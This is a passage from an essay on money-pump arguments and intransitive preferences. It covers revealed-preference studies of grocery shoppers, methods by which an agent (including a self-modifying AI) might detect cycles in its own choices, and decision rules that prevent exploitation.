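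In *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, competing lenders offer good terms for fast repayment and much worse ones for any delay. Borrowers who overestimate their self-control, even slightly, expect to repay fast, so they borrow too much and then put off most of the repayment. They end up much worse off than borrowers who judge their self-control accurately.

### How much could a trader take from real shoppers?

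*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) estimated how much money a trader could have pumped from households, using records of their grocery shopping. A small example from *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) illustrates the idea. It has two goods, which we can call coffee and sugar.

| | Coffee price | Sugar price | She buys | She pays | Cost of the other month's basket |
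|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 coffee, 2 sugar | $5 | $4 |
| Month 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 coffee, 1 sugar | $5 | $4 |

Each month the shopper bought the more expensive of the two baskets, so her purchases suggest that she prefers each basket to the other. A trader could sell her the basket she wants each month at the shop price and buy the cheaper one for himself. He would make $1 a month, and after two months he would have the same stock of coffee and sugar he started with. She could have had the same groceries for $8 by buying each basket in the month when it was cheaper.

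The money pump index is the trader's profit divided by what the shopper spent, which here is $2 out of $10, or 20 per cent. For baskets x and x′ bought at prices p and p′, it is

index = [p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′)

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Longer cycles add more terms of the same kind.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for cycles of two, three or four periods, since there were too many longer ones to check. They found at least one cycle in 396 households, or 80 per cent. But the amounts were small. The index averaged about 6 per cent, which comes to $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213, and only a few households had a typical violation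 of more than 10 per cent. Older, poorer and less educated households scored higher.

Even these figures may exaggerate the inconsistency. The calculation used shelf prices, but in about one purchase in seven the shopper paid a different price, usually because of a coupon. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors of that size, none of the violations was large enough to rule out perfectly consistent shopping. Their test is lenient, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5 per cent of the violations were large enough to rule it out.

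A pump can also exist when nothing is wrong with the shopper. In another example from Lanier and colleagues, a shopper buys one unit each of two goods when each costs $1, and two units of each when each costs $2. A trader could make $2 from this. But she may want more of both goods during the festive season, whatever the price. In that case she has lost nothing by her own standards, so this is not a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense. The study of the 494 households leaves out such cases because it counts only cycles in which the trader could have made money, or at least broken even, in every round.

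Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character", and no one actually extracted money from these households. To do so, someone would have had to predict what each family would buy and store bacon and ice cream from one month to another. It is hard to see how that could have been profitable when a typical violation was worth so little.

### Losses without an adversary

Omohundro's travelling agent loses petrol and time without a trader. The roads are always open, so it can go round its three cities as often as it likes. An ordinary environment can cause such losses only if the agent can leave each option and later return to it, and if each move uses up less than the agent would give up to make it.

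In many choices, an agent with circular preferences loses nothing. Someone who prefers curry to pasta, pasta to fish and fish to curry may have each in turn, but she was going to eat dinner anyway. Someone with the same pattern of preferences about flats could lose thousands in moving costs, but only slowly, because she would have to wait for each lease to end. Circular preferences are more dangerous to an agent that can switch quickly and often. A computer program that keeps moving between three tasks, and has to reload its data each time, loses very little per switch but may switch thousands of times an hour. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro gives no estimate of how common such preferences are.

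Bales argues that losses of this kind justify only limited immunity to exploitation. They give the agent a reason to fix only the cycles it is likely to go round in its environment. An adversary makes it more worthwhile to fix others too, because he can look for flaws that the agent would never have run into by accident.

Bales also offers some evidence from institutions. A board of three directors can have cyclic preferences in the same way as the agent that scored options on three criteria. Each director's preferences can be transitive while the board, by two votes to one, prefers plan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Something similar can happen to a democracy over time, if one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Companies and countries face strong competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote and many countries are still democracies. Bales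 infers that the danger from such cycles is small in practice, or that these arrangements have benefits that outweigh it.

He offers this as suggestive, not decisive, and that seems right. The examples show that an organisation can be exploitable and still survive among capable rivals. But survival is a poor measure of loss, since a country whose governments keep cancelling each other's railways may waste a great deal of money and still exist. Boards may also be safe simply because their directors seldom disagree in this pattern. And a company cannot rewrite its directors' preferences, while Omohundro's AI can rewrite its own, so the company may have losses that the AI could avoid.

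### What the agent must expect of its trading partners

An agent's expected loss from adversaries is large only if it believes that it will meet traders who know its faulty preferences, that they will have the right goods, that no rival will undercut them, and that they will find running the money pump more profitable than leaving the agent alone. If each of these four conditions had an independent one-in-ten chance of holding, all four would hold only once in 10,000 times.

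They are unlikely to be independent, though, because the incentive to look for an agent's irrationalities grows with the agent's wealth. Nobody would spend £50,000 studying a shopper who might lose $12.80. But if an AI managed billions of pounds, a trader might well spend that much studying it, then buy up the necessary goods and arrange to be the only one trading with it. An agent that expects to become rich should therefore expect its flaws to attract more attention.

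The risk of loss also depends on the kind of trading. An AI with a cycle in its preferences risks little beyond the cost of its own pointless trades if it buys standard goods at posted prices and can choose from many sellers. It would risk much more if it negotiated privately with one trader after another, and those traders had copies of its code and told each other what they had found.

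## How could an agent find an inconsistency in its own preferences?

An AI that negotiates privately with well-informed traders has good reason to find the flaws in its preferences before the traders do. It could check its accounts for losses, search its past choices for a cycle, or ask itself what it would choose in situations it has never faced.

### Checking for losses

The simplest method needs only a running list of the agent's goods and remaining money. After every trade, the agent looks for an earlier entry with the same goods and more money. In the basic money pump, it finds one after the third swap, when it holds A again but has 3 units less money. Omohundro's driver could do the same by recording his location and how much he had spent on petrol.

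This check can't prevent losses in the first cycle, and it works only if the agent remembers a whole cycle. If the agent kept only its last ten entries, a trader could lead it through a cycle of twenty goods indefinitely.

The check also raises false alarms. After a week's holiday in Paris, or a year of insuring a house that didn't burn down, a person owns the same things as before and has less money. To distinguish these cases from a money pump, the agent would have to count the holiday and the protection as things received.

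But some real losses look like bad luck. If the ticket holder in the Allais example pays for the risky ticket and the draw then goes against it, its accounts look like those of anyone who lost a bet. To discover that it would have lost money whatever the draw, the agent has to know which offer it would have accepted next and what it would have had if it had refused every offer.

Even when the check finds a loss, it may not reveal the cause. The academic who paid $20 to keep her full professorship has only that payment in her accounts. Her preferences about the associate and assistant posts partly caused the loss, but she never held either post.

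### Searching past choices

An agent can find more if it keeps a choice record, a stored list of the options it chose and the ones it turned down each time. From this it can draw a preference graph, with a point for each option and an arrow from each chosen option to each one turned down for it. Cyclic preferences then appear as a loop of arrows. The choices may come from separate occasions, so the agent can find the loop before any trader exploits it.

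Suppose the agent has five options and has made six choices: A over E, A over B, B over C, C over E, C over D, and D over B. A depth-first search starts at one option and follows arrows as far as it can before going back to try another route.

| Step | Arrow | Path so far | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to E | A, E | E beat nothing, so it marks E as finished and goes back to A |
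| 2 | A to B | A, B | Goes on from B |
| 3 | B to C | A, B, C | Goes on from C |
| 4 | C to E | A, B, C | E is already finished, so it tries C's other arrow |
| 5 | C to D | A, B, C, D | Goes on from D |
| 6 | D to B | A, B, C, D, B | B is already on the path, so it reports a cycle of B, C and D |

The search reached E twice, which is consistent because A and C can both be better than E. It also returned to B along a single path, so the agent preferred B to C, C to D, and D to B. The search follows each arrow at most once, so a record twice as long takes roughly twice as much work. Deciding which of the three arrows to remove is a separate problem, and in a large graph with many overlapping cycles it can be much harder than finding a cycle.

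A search for loops won't find every violation of the axioms. The two choices in the Allais paradox, L1 over L2 and L4 over L3, have no lottery in common, so their arrows can't form a loop. To find that violation, the agent would have to check whether any scale of utilities fitted both choices. The search also misses gaps in the agent's preferences. If the woman with the two job offers tosses a coin and goes to Leeds, her record will contain an arrow from Leeds to Lisbon, just as if she had preferred Leeds.

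### Choices under a budget

An agent often spends a budget on whatever it likes best at current prices, rather than choosing between two options. Economists can still infer its preferences from what it buys. If a shopper bought one basket when she could have afforded another, they conclude that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket would also have left her with change, they conclude that she likes the first more, since she could have had the other and something extra.

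The standard test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Write pᵢ for the prices on occasion i and qᵢ for the basket she bought. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, say that she directly prefers qᵢ to qⱼ if pᵢqᵢ ≥ pᵢqⱼ, meaning that qⱼ cost no more than what she spent. GARP holds if, whenever a chain of direct preferences leads from qᵢ to qⱼ,

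pⱼqⱼ ≤ pⱼqᵢ

In words, when she bought the basket at the end of the chain, the one at the start was not cheaper.

Here is a shopper with $2 a week to spend on one tin of something hot to drink.

| Week | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | Coffee |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | Tea |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | Cocoa |

Her choices over the three weeks together violate GARP, although her choices in any two of the weeks are consistent. She chose coffee over tea in week 1, and tea over cocoa in week 2, when she couldn't afford coffee. Those choices imply that she prefers coffee to cocoa, but in week 3 she bought cocoa when coffee was cheaper.

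The test matters because of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a set of purchases could have come from someone maximizing a continuous utility function that increases with the amount of each good if and only if the set contains no cycle with a strict preference in it. A cycle made up only of ties is harmless because the shopper may be indifferent. An agent that passes the test learns that some utility function fits its purchases so far, but its next purchase could still be inconsistent with them.

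The number of steps in the usual test of GARP grows with the cube of the number of purchases. Talla Nobibon and colleagues reduced this to the square with a depth-first search, which groups purchases that all lead to one another through chains of preferences, then looks for a strict preference inside any group. For 1,000 purchases, this reduces the number of steps from roughly a billion to roughly a million.

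### What the record leaves out

Missing data is a bigger obstacle than computing time. An agent with 1,000 options has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs to compare. Suppose its record covers a random 1 per cent of them, or about 5,000 choices. The agent can see the whole of a given three-way cycle only if its record contains all three pairs, and the probability of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

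The options form about 166 million groups of three. If one in a hundred of these were cyclic, the agent would have nearly 1.7 million three-way cycles but could expect to see only one or two of them. It might well find longer loops, since there are far more possible loops of ten options than of three. A longer loop would show the agent that its preferences were inconsistent, even if it had never seen three that clashed.

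An agent's choices aren't a random sample of the possible pairs, which can make an inconsistency even harder to find. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes a man who goes to buy the simplest model of a small car for $2,089. The salesman offers him power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and he accepts because the difference seems negligible. For the same reason he adds a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and so on until the price is $2,593. He may now prefer the plain car, because he would never have paid $504 for all the extras together. Each upgrade shows that he preferred the new version to the previous one, but his choices don't reveal a cycle unless he compares the last car with the first. Tversky thinks people overlook their own cycles partly because they make most decisions in sequence, and an option they have dropped is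 often no longer available.

### Questions about choices it has never faced

The car buyer could close the loop by asking himself whether he would rather have the $2,593 car or the plain one. An agent can do this for any pair missing from its record. It can also use such questions to shrink a long loop. If its search has found a loop of 16 options, it can pick two on opposite sides and ask itself which it prefers. Either preference adds an arrow across the loop, which creates a shorter loop of nine options. If the agent has a strict preference every time, repeating this will reduce the loop to three options in at most four questions.

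Checking every pair takes far longer. With 1,000 options, the agent would need almost six days at one question a second. A sorting program could put the options in order with fewer than 10,000 questions, but only by assuming that the agent's preferences were transitive, so it would skip the questions that could expose a cycle.

An agent that could read its own decision rule might find an inconsistency without asking itself about particular options. Tversky imagines an employer who hires the more intelligent of two candidates, unless their IQ scores are within three points of each other, in which case he hires the more experienced one. Suppose X has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Y has 123 and four years, and Z has 126 and two years. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z for experience, but Z to X for intelligence.

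Tversky proves a more general result about agents that compare options one feature at a time and add up the advantages. Such an agent prefers x to y when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0

Here uᵢ is how good an option is on feature i, and φᵢ determines how much weight a difference of a given size receives. With three or more features, the agent's preferences are transitive only if every φᵢ is a straight line, so that doubling a difference doubles its weight. An AI that found a curved φᵢ in its own code would know that its preferences contained a cycle, even if its record contained none. But it would not know whether it would ever meet the options in that cycle. A neural network has no such rule written out in its code, so it would have to ask itself which option it prefers in particular pairs.

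An agent shouldn't rely on asking itself a general question such as "Am I consistent?" One of Tversky's experimental subjects accurately described the rule that had produced his cyclic choices. When the interviewer asked whether the rule might lead to such choices, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

### Noise

An agent whose record of choices contains a loop may not have cyclic preferences. People often answer the same question differently on different days, and a single mistake can create a loop. Suppose an agent ranks 1,000 options in a consistent order but chooses the wrong option in 5 per cent of pairs. About one in 21 groups of three options will then look cyclic, so a complete record would contain nearly eight million false cycles.

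The number of cycles is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this with a decision maker who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones among the integers from 0 to 101, with one exception. He has one cycle if the exception is preferring 0 to 2, but 100 if it is preferring 0 to 101.

An agent can guard against slips by asking itself the same question several times, but this helps only if its answers can vary. A program that always gives the same answer to the same words will need to reword the question. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) found in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that even small changes in presentation could greatly alter a language model's choices.

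The best-known experiment on the subject also relied on repetition. Tversky offered people five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Each gamble had a slightly better chance of winning than the one before and a prize 25 cents smaller. He screened 18 Harvard students and picked the eight whose choices seemed most likely to form a cycle, then gave them every pair 20 times over five weeks. Most of them tended to take the bigger prize when two gambles were close together in the list and the better chance when they were far apart. One student chose each gamble over the next in at least 15 of the 20 trials, yet chose the last over the first in 17. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices.

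Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't show that she ever had cyclic preferences. In their example, an adviser meets her student Jim three times a week in one of three places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of the three days, and always chooses whichever place is nearer. Her preferences therefore form a simple ranking on any one day, and the cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices across days.

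If a person always chooses according to some transitive ranking, but the ranking may vary, then the probabilities of her choices must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for any three options. Jim's adviser scores exactly 1, so she passes. Another student's adviser chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. His majority choices form no cycle, but he scores 1.1. If both of the first two preferences hold on at least 80 per cent of occasions, as they must, then he should choose A over C at least that often.

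When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, only one failed by more than chance could easily explain. They repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, and again only one clearly failed. But Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data together with four later versions of the experiment. For 27 of the 90 people whose choices they could examine, they found strong support for a model of choice that breaks the inequality. So some people probably do have cyclic preferences about these gambles, but psychologists still disagree about how many, even with 20 answers to every question.

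Whether an agent should repair its preferences depends partly on whether they are cyclic or varying. Someone who knew the adviser's timetable could charge her a small fee three times a week to move the meeting closer. She would get a shorter walk each time, so she would have lost nothing by her own standards and would have no flaw to repair.

### What counts as the same outcome

Jim's mistake can also be seen as describing his options too coarsely, since he treated "the library when she is teaching next door" and "the library when she is teaching across campus" as the same option. The opposite mistake is to distinguish too many options. Suppose an agent pays a penny on Monday to swap an apple for a pear, another on Tuesday to swap the pear for a plum, and another on Wednesday to swap the plum for an apple.

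| How it describes outcomes | Points in the graph | Arrows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By fruit | 3 | Pear to apple, plum to pear, apple to plum | A cycle |
| By fruit and day | 6 | Monday's pear to Monday's apple, Tuesday's plum to Tuesday's pear, Wednesday's apple to Wednesday's plum | Three separate arrows |

If the date is part of every outcome, the same option never comes up on two different days, so choices made on different days can never form a loop. The agent could lose a penny a day for years without finding an inconsistency. The loss check would also fail, because an apple on Wednesday would count as a different outcome from the apple the agent held on Monday.

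Whether the three swaps were a mistake depends on what the agent wants. If it enjoys a change of fruit, it got what it paid for, but if it cares only about which fruit it has at the end of the week, it wasted threepence. To apply Gustafsson's rule, which counts only differences the agent could rationally care about, the agent must already know which differences matter to it. It could ask itself whether it would give up anything to have an apple on Monday rather than on Tuesday, but that is another question about its preferences, and it could get the answer wrong.

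### Old choices

A record can also combine choices from before and after a change of taste. Suppose someone preferred tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa five years ago, but now likes cocoa best. If she now chooses cocoa over tea, her record will contain a cycle, even though her preferences were transitive at both times. Tversky points out that people can misuse this explanation. If they have faced each choice only once, they can always say that they changed their minds, and so fail to notice a real cycle.

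The agent could ignore everything older than a year, but it would lose most of its evidence. If it built up its 1 per cent of pairs evenly over ten years, the last year would cover only 0.1 per cent. The chance that its evidence covered all three pairs in a given three-way cycle would drop from one in a million to one in a billion.

It is better to use the old record to find possible inconsistencies, then check them. When the agent finds a loop, it can ask itself all three questions again within a few seconds. If its tastes have changed, at least one answer should be different. This check is especially useful for an AI that rewrites itself, because its record may include choices made by an earlier version with different tastes. If it has kept a copy of that version, it can ask both the same question.

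### When the self-assessment is wrong

Even a careful agent will sometimes find fault with a sound preference. The philosopher Eno Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, examines the same kind of error in beliefs. In his main example, an AI correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns it that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't identify any mistake. Because of the warning, the AI's self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, rates this one as unjustified. Agolli argues that a policy of always dropping conclusions rated this way can make an AI worse at telling good conclusions from bad ones, even if its self-assessment is usually right.

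He imagines 1,000 conclusions that have each triggered a warning of this kind. Sound reasoning led to 100 of them and faulty reasoning to the other 900. The AI keeps a conclusion only if a certain internal signal, such as high confidence, accompanies it. The self-assessment has no access to this signal and relies on other evidence, such as the result of an imperfect check.

| | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
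| AI keeps it, self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| AI keeps it, self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |
| AI drops it, self-assessment approves | 2 | 19 |
| AI drops it, self-assessment rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. If the AI gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each faulty one, it scores 95 − 45 = 50 by following the signal, and 38 − 1 = 37 if it also drops whatever its self-assessment rejects. The two policies differ only in the 101 cases where the AI would have kept a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. So even a self-assessment with a good overall record should not necessarily override the signal when the two disagree.

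Agolli concludes that the AI should check its work after a negative verdict, but shouldn't automatically withdraw the conclusion. He chose the numbers to show that such a case is possible, and he acknowledges that no study has shown that any current system works this way.

Something similar could happen with preferences. If Jim's adviser were an AI whose record left out where it was teaching, a search would find a cycle. The AI might break the cycle by ranking the alumni centre first, the library second and the coffee shop third on every day of the week. It would then sometimes choose the longer journey on Wednesdays and Fridays. Its original choices depended on where it was teaching, which the search could not detect, just as the software AI's self-assessment could not detect its signal.

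The comparison has limits. The evaluator's warning doesn't show where the mistake is, while a cycle shows which choices conflict. If the agent recorded those choices correctly, described the outcomes properly and had the same tastes throughout, its preferences are certainly inconsistent. Agolli's scoring also can't be applied to preferences, because a programmer can test whether software has a flaw, but nobody can test whether the agent ought to prefer A to B. His count of 57 and 44 therefore has no equivalent here.

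His advice to check before withdrawing still applies here, and so does a warning about the opposite error. He points out that an AI trained to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree could succeed by learning to approve of everything it already believes. Similarly, an agent that only wanted to get rid of its preference cycles could redescribe outcomes until no cycles remained.

### Telling an error from a preference

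To find its own inconsistencies, an agent needs a record of its choices that includes the options it turned down, with their prices and dates. This should be easy for a computer to keep. The agent also needs a stable description of outcomes, settled before it starts searching so that it can't explain away whatever it finds. Finally, it needs to tell errors from preferences, which it can partly do by repeating the questions close together, in different words and with every relevant circumstance stated. If its answers still form a cycle, a slip or a change of taste is unlikely to be the cause.

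The agent may still be unsure whether it has made a mistake. In a second experiment, Tversky had 15 students choose between applicants to a college, and most students' choices formed more cycles than a transitive model could account for. None of the students had noticed their cycles, and a few firmly denied having made any and asked to see the record. One looked at his own cycles and said that he must have made a mistake somewhere. Tversky then explained that the student seemed to have followed a rule of ignoring small differences in intellectual ability. The student replied that this was a reasonable way to choose, and that he had probably made some decisions that way.

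## Can a simple rule stop the losses without changing the preferences?

Tversky's student saw the cycle in his choices and still thought his way of choosing was reasonable. An agent that views its own preferences the same way can keep them and add a blocking rule to its choice procedure. Some of these rules need only one stored number, while others need a complete plan.

The basic money pump is a first test for a simple rule. A trader leads an agent without foresight from A to C, then to B and back to A, charging 1 unit for each swap.

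### Spending limits and bans on buying back

The agent can cap its losses by adding up what it pays for swaps and refusing any swap that would take the total over a limit. It has to count every payment, because halfway round a cycle it can't tell a loss from a purchase. With a limit of 10 units, it goes round the cycle three times, pays a tenth unit for C, and stops. The cap limits the agent's losses but doesn't prevent them, and once the agent reaches the limit, it can't buy anything else, however good. If it resets the total every month so that it can keep buying, the trader can exploit it again every month.

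The agent could instead refuse to pay for anything it has given up before. It pays for C and then for B, but refuses when the trader offers A back. It now has B and is 2 units poorer. This is no longer a money pump in the strict sense, because the agent hasn't bought back what it started with, but the agent prefers A to B and could have kept A without paying anything.

The trader can also get round this ban by giving A back free. The agent accepts, because the ban covers only payments, and ends up with A again but 2 units poorer. All three goods are then on its list, so he can't charge for any of them again. The ban therefore limits him to the fees from the first cycle, so it protects the agent much better against a cycle of three goods than against a cycle of a hundred. It also blocks some sensible trades, since someone who follows it and sells her bicycle in autumn can't buy it back in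 spring, even at a bargain price.

Neither rule protects the academic with foresight from the corrupt dean. The $20 he asks for at the start is probably within her cap, and she has never given up the post she pays to keep.

### Remembering what it turned down

Thornley's rule requires the agent to keep a list of the options it has turned down and never to choose anything it likes strictly less than one of them. He meant the rule for agents with gaps in their preferences, such as the woman choosing between Leeds and Lisbon.

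Without the rule, she could lose a £100 bonus by swapping Leeds with the bonus for Lisbon, and then Lisbon for Leeds without it. Under the rule, she refuses the second swap because she has already turned down Leeds with the bonus. This goes against none of her preferences, since she has none between Lisbon and Leeds without the bonus.

The rule also defeats the longer pump that Gustafsson designed for cautious agents with gaps. Suppose she now has a Leeds offer with a £300 bonus, and that none of the sums involved is large enough to give her a preference between the two cities. A trader makes her these offers:

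1. She can pay £100 and keep the Leeds job, which leaves her £200 of the bonus.
2. If she refuses, she can pay £200 and keep the Leeds job, which leaves her £100.
3. If she refuses that, she can have the Lisbon job with a £100 moving allowance.
4. If she refuses that too, she can have the Lisbon job without the allowance, or keep the Leeds job and the whole £300.

Without the rule, she might take Lisbon without the allowance at the end, since she has no preference against it. To avoid that, she would accept Lisbon with the allowance one step earlier. At the second offer, she might accept or refuse, and one of those choices leaves her only £100 of her bonus. So she pays £100 at the start to avoid that risk, although she could have kept all £300 by refusing every offer.

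With the rule, she can't end up in Lisbon without the allowance, because by then she would have turned down Lisbon with the allowance. If she reached the last offer, she would keep the Leeds job and the £300. She also couldn't accept the second offer after refusing the first, which was better. She doesn't pay because she has nothing to insure against.

Thornley also shows that the rule never forces such an agent to act against a strict preference. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. She prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because she likes it less than X. If her strict preferences are transitive, she must like Z less than X too. Then everything she could get by turning down X was worse than X, so with foresight she would not have turned it down. The argument assumes that she knows the offers in advance, but not that her preferences are complete.

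An agent with a cycle lacks the transitivity that this argument needs. In the basic pump, it gives up A and pays 1 unit for C. When the trader offers B, the agent must refuse because it likes B less than A. It ends up with C less 1 unit, which it prefers to what it had at the start, so the trader has made one ordinary sale. But the agent has gone against its preference for B over C. If the trader offers B again, the rule forbids both options. The agent can't take B because it turned down A, and it can't keep C because it has just turned down B.

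Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) found the same limit for single choices. Under his rule, strong maximality, the agent rules out every option it likes less than another on offer, then every option it considers exactly as good as one it has ruled out. Bradley proves that the rule is guaranteed to leave at least one option only if the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. An agent with our cycle would rule out all three options if offered A, B and C together.

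The dean's three offers show that no cleverer rule could keep an agent with cyclic preferences from acting against them. If the academic foresees where each refusal leads, she has only three ways to avoid paying the $20.

| She ends up with | She has chosen it over | Which she prefers because |
|---|---|---|
| The associate post | The full professorship less $20 | It has more prestige |
| The assistant post | The associate post | It has more prestige |
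| The full professorship, at no charge | The assistant post | It pays much more |

Thornley's rule leads her to the last of these. She has turned down the associate post, so she can't take the assistant post, which she likes less. She avoids the loss, but she can't act on one of her three preferences.

### Petersen's proof

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turns Thornley's idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans rather than single swaps. At each point, it finds the plans that Bradley's rule permits, then discards any that are worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. The agent uses its history only to choose among plans that its preferences already permit, so it never has to act against those preferences.

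Planning also lets the agent make gains that a list of refusals would miss. Suppose the woman has the Leeds job without a bonus, and can swap it for the Lisbon job, then swap that for the Leeds job with a £100 bonus. If she moved only when she preferred the new job to the old one, she would stay and miss the £100. Under Petersen's rule she can't stay, because making both swaps is a better plan. She may end up with either the Lisbon job or the Leeds job with the bonus.

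Petersen proves that an agent with gaps but no cycles in its preferences can follow this rule and never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. He also shows that foresight and Bradley's rule are not enough without the rule about earlier plans.

The result extends to plans that depend on chance. If the agent picks the best plan afresh at every step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent uses foresight, the proof doesn't need that condition. In both cases, Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same. He represents an agent with gaps in its preferences by several scales of value, and the agent prefers one plan to another only when the plan's probability-weighted value is higher on every scale. The proof therefore doesn't cover people with Allais preferences, which no such scale can represent.

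### Making a plan and keeping to it

Those people could try resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen introduced in 1990. Before the first offer, a resolute agent considers every possible outcome and chooses a plan, which it follows even if it later prefers to do something else.

In the basic pump, no plan is best, because for each of the four possible results, the agent prefers one of the others. Gustafsson discusses a rule for such cases. The agent rules out an option only if it prefers some other option both to that one and to everything it likes less than that one. This rules out A less 3 units, because the agent prefers A both to that result and to everything it likes less than that result. The agent can plan to end up with any of the other three, and if it keeps to its plan, the trader can't lead it round the cycle.

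The trader asks the ticket holder, who has Allais preferences, to pay $100 to avoid a later offer. She can plan to refuse everything, which lets her keep both her $100 and the risky ticket she prefers. But if the draw succeeds, following the plan means turning down a certain $1 million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million, even though she would rather have the million at that moment.

Gustafsson asks what could make her turn it down. He thinks she would be irrational to simply act against her preference, because her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about, including any value she puts on keeping to plans. The plan was better than having none when she made it, but the alternative now is a certain million, which she prefers.

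She might instead change her preferences when she makes the plan, so that she no longer wants the million when the time comes. She would then be safe, but only by giving up the preferences Gustafsson was criticising, so in Omohundro's terms she would have repaired herself.

The economist Mark Machina offered another defence in the 1980s, arguing that people with such preferences need not treat a risk as irrelevant once it is over. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them. The child who loses asks her to toss again, pointing out that she prefers tossing a coin to choosing. She refuses, because he has already had his chance. Similarly, the ticket holder might see a million offered after she has run an 89 per cent risk of getting nothing as different from a million she could have had without any risk.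 If so, she isn't acting against her preferences when she turns down the first.

Gustafsson rejects defences of this type too. He argues that the options a person can no longer have are a sunk cost, and that it is irrational to care about an old plan, or about having been money-pumped, for its own sake. I think most readers would agree that the mother is a harder case for him than the ticket holder, because fairness to the child who lost seems a good reason to care about a coin toss that is over.

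Several critics reply that he has assumed what he needs to prove. His arguments against resolute choice depend on the principle that an agent should consider only what it can still get. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects that principle because in some decision problems an agent does better by following the policy that was best from the start. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, argues more simply that an agent that knows the trader's plan can refuse a swap it would like, because refusing will leave it better off at the end.

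Omohundro's prediction doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. His AI aims to avoid waste, and an agent that Gustafsson would call irrational for one moment may still keep all its money. Gustafsson also objects that an agent which makes itself unable to abandon a plan is using an option the trader didn't offer. But an AI that can rewrite its own code has that option, because if it can install a new utility function, it can presumably install a few lines that hold it to a plan.

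An agent that can give itself rules can also delete them. When the draw succeeds, the ticket holder wants the million, and if she were an AI with access to her own code, she would want to remove the rule that stopped her from taking it. The rule would protect her only if she had made it hard to remove. The woman with the two job offers doesn't have this problem, because her rule never stops her from doing what she prefers.

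### How the rules compare

| Rule | Result of the basic pump | Against the dean | What the agent must remember | Good trades it forgoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 units on payments | C less 10 units | Pays, if the fee is within the cap | A running total | Every purchase after it reaches the cap |
| Never pay for anything given up | B less 2 units, or A less 2 if the trader returns A free | Pays | Everything it has given up | Buying back something it needs again |
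| Never choose anything worse than an option turned down | C less 1 unit | Pays nothing | The options it has turned down | Some swaps it would prefer, if it has a cycle |
| Keep to a plan | A, C less 1 unit or B less 2 units | Pays nothing | The plan | Good offers that the plan left out |

### Forgetting, new traders and surprises

Thornley's rule fails if the agent forgets what it turned down. Suppose an AI has the same gap as the woman and has just given up Leeds with the £100 bonus for Lisbon. If someone then wipes its memory, it may swap Lisbon for Leeds without the bonus. An AI that starts every conversation with an empty memory has this weakness even if nobody attacks it. An agent that has repaired its preferences does not, because it ranks the jobs the same way whatever it has forgotten.

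The agent doesn't need to remember much, though, if its strict preferences are transitive. Anything worse than Leeds with a £100 bonus is then also worse than Leeds with £200, so once the agent has turned down the £200 offer, it can forget the £100 one. An agent that can rank all the Leeds offers against each other, and all the Lisbon offers, needs to remember at most two offers, the best it has turned down in each city. An agent with cyclic preferences can't shorten its list this way.

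A new trader makes no difference if the agent keeps one list for everyone, because the list concerns options, whoever offers them. The agent could still be exploited if it started a new list for each trader, or if several copies of an AI traded for the same owner without sharing their lists. One copy could trade Leeds with the bonus for Lisbon, and another could then trade Lisbon for Leeds without the bonus.

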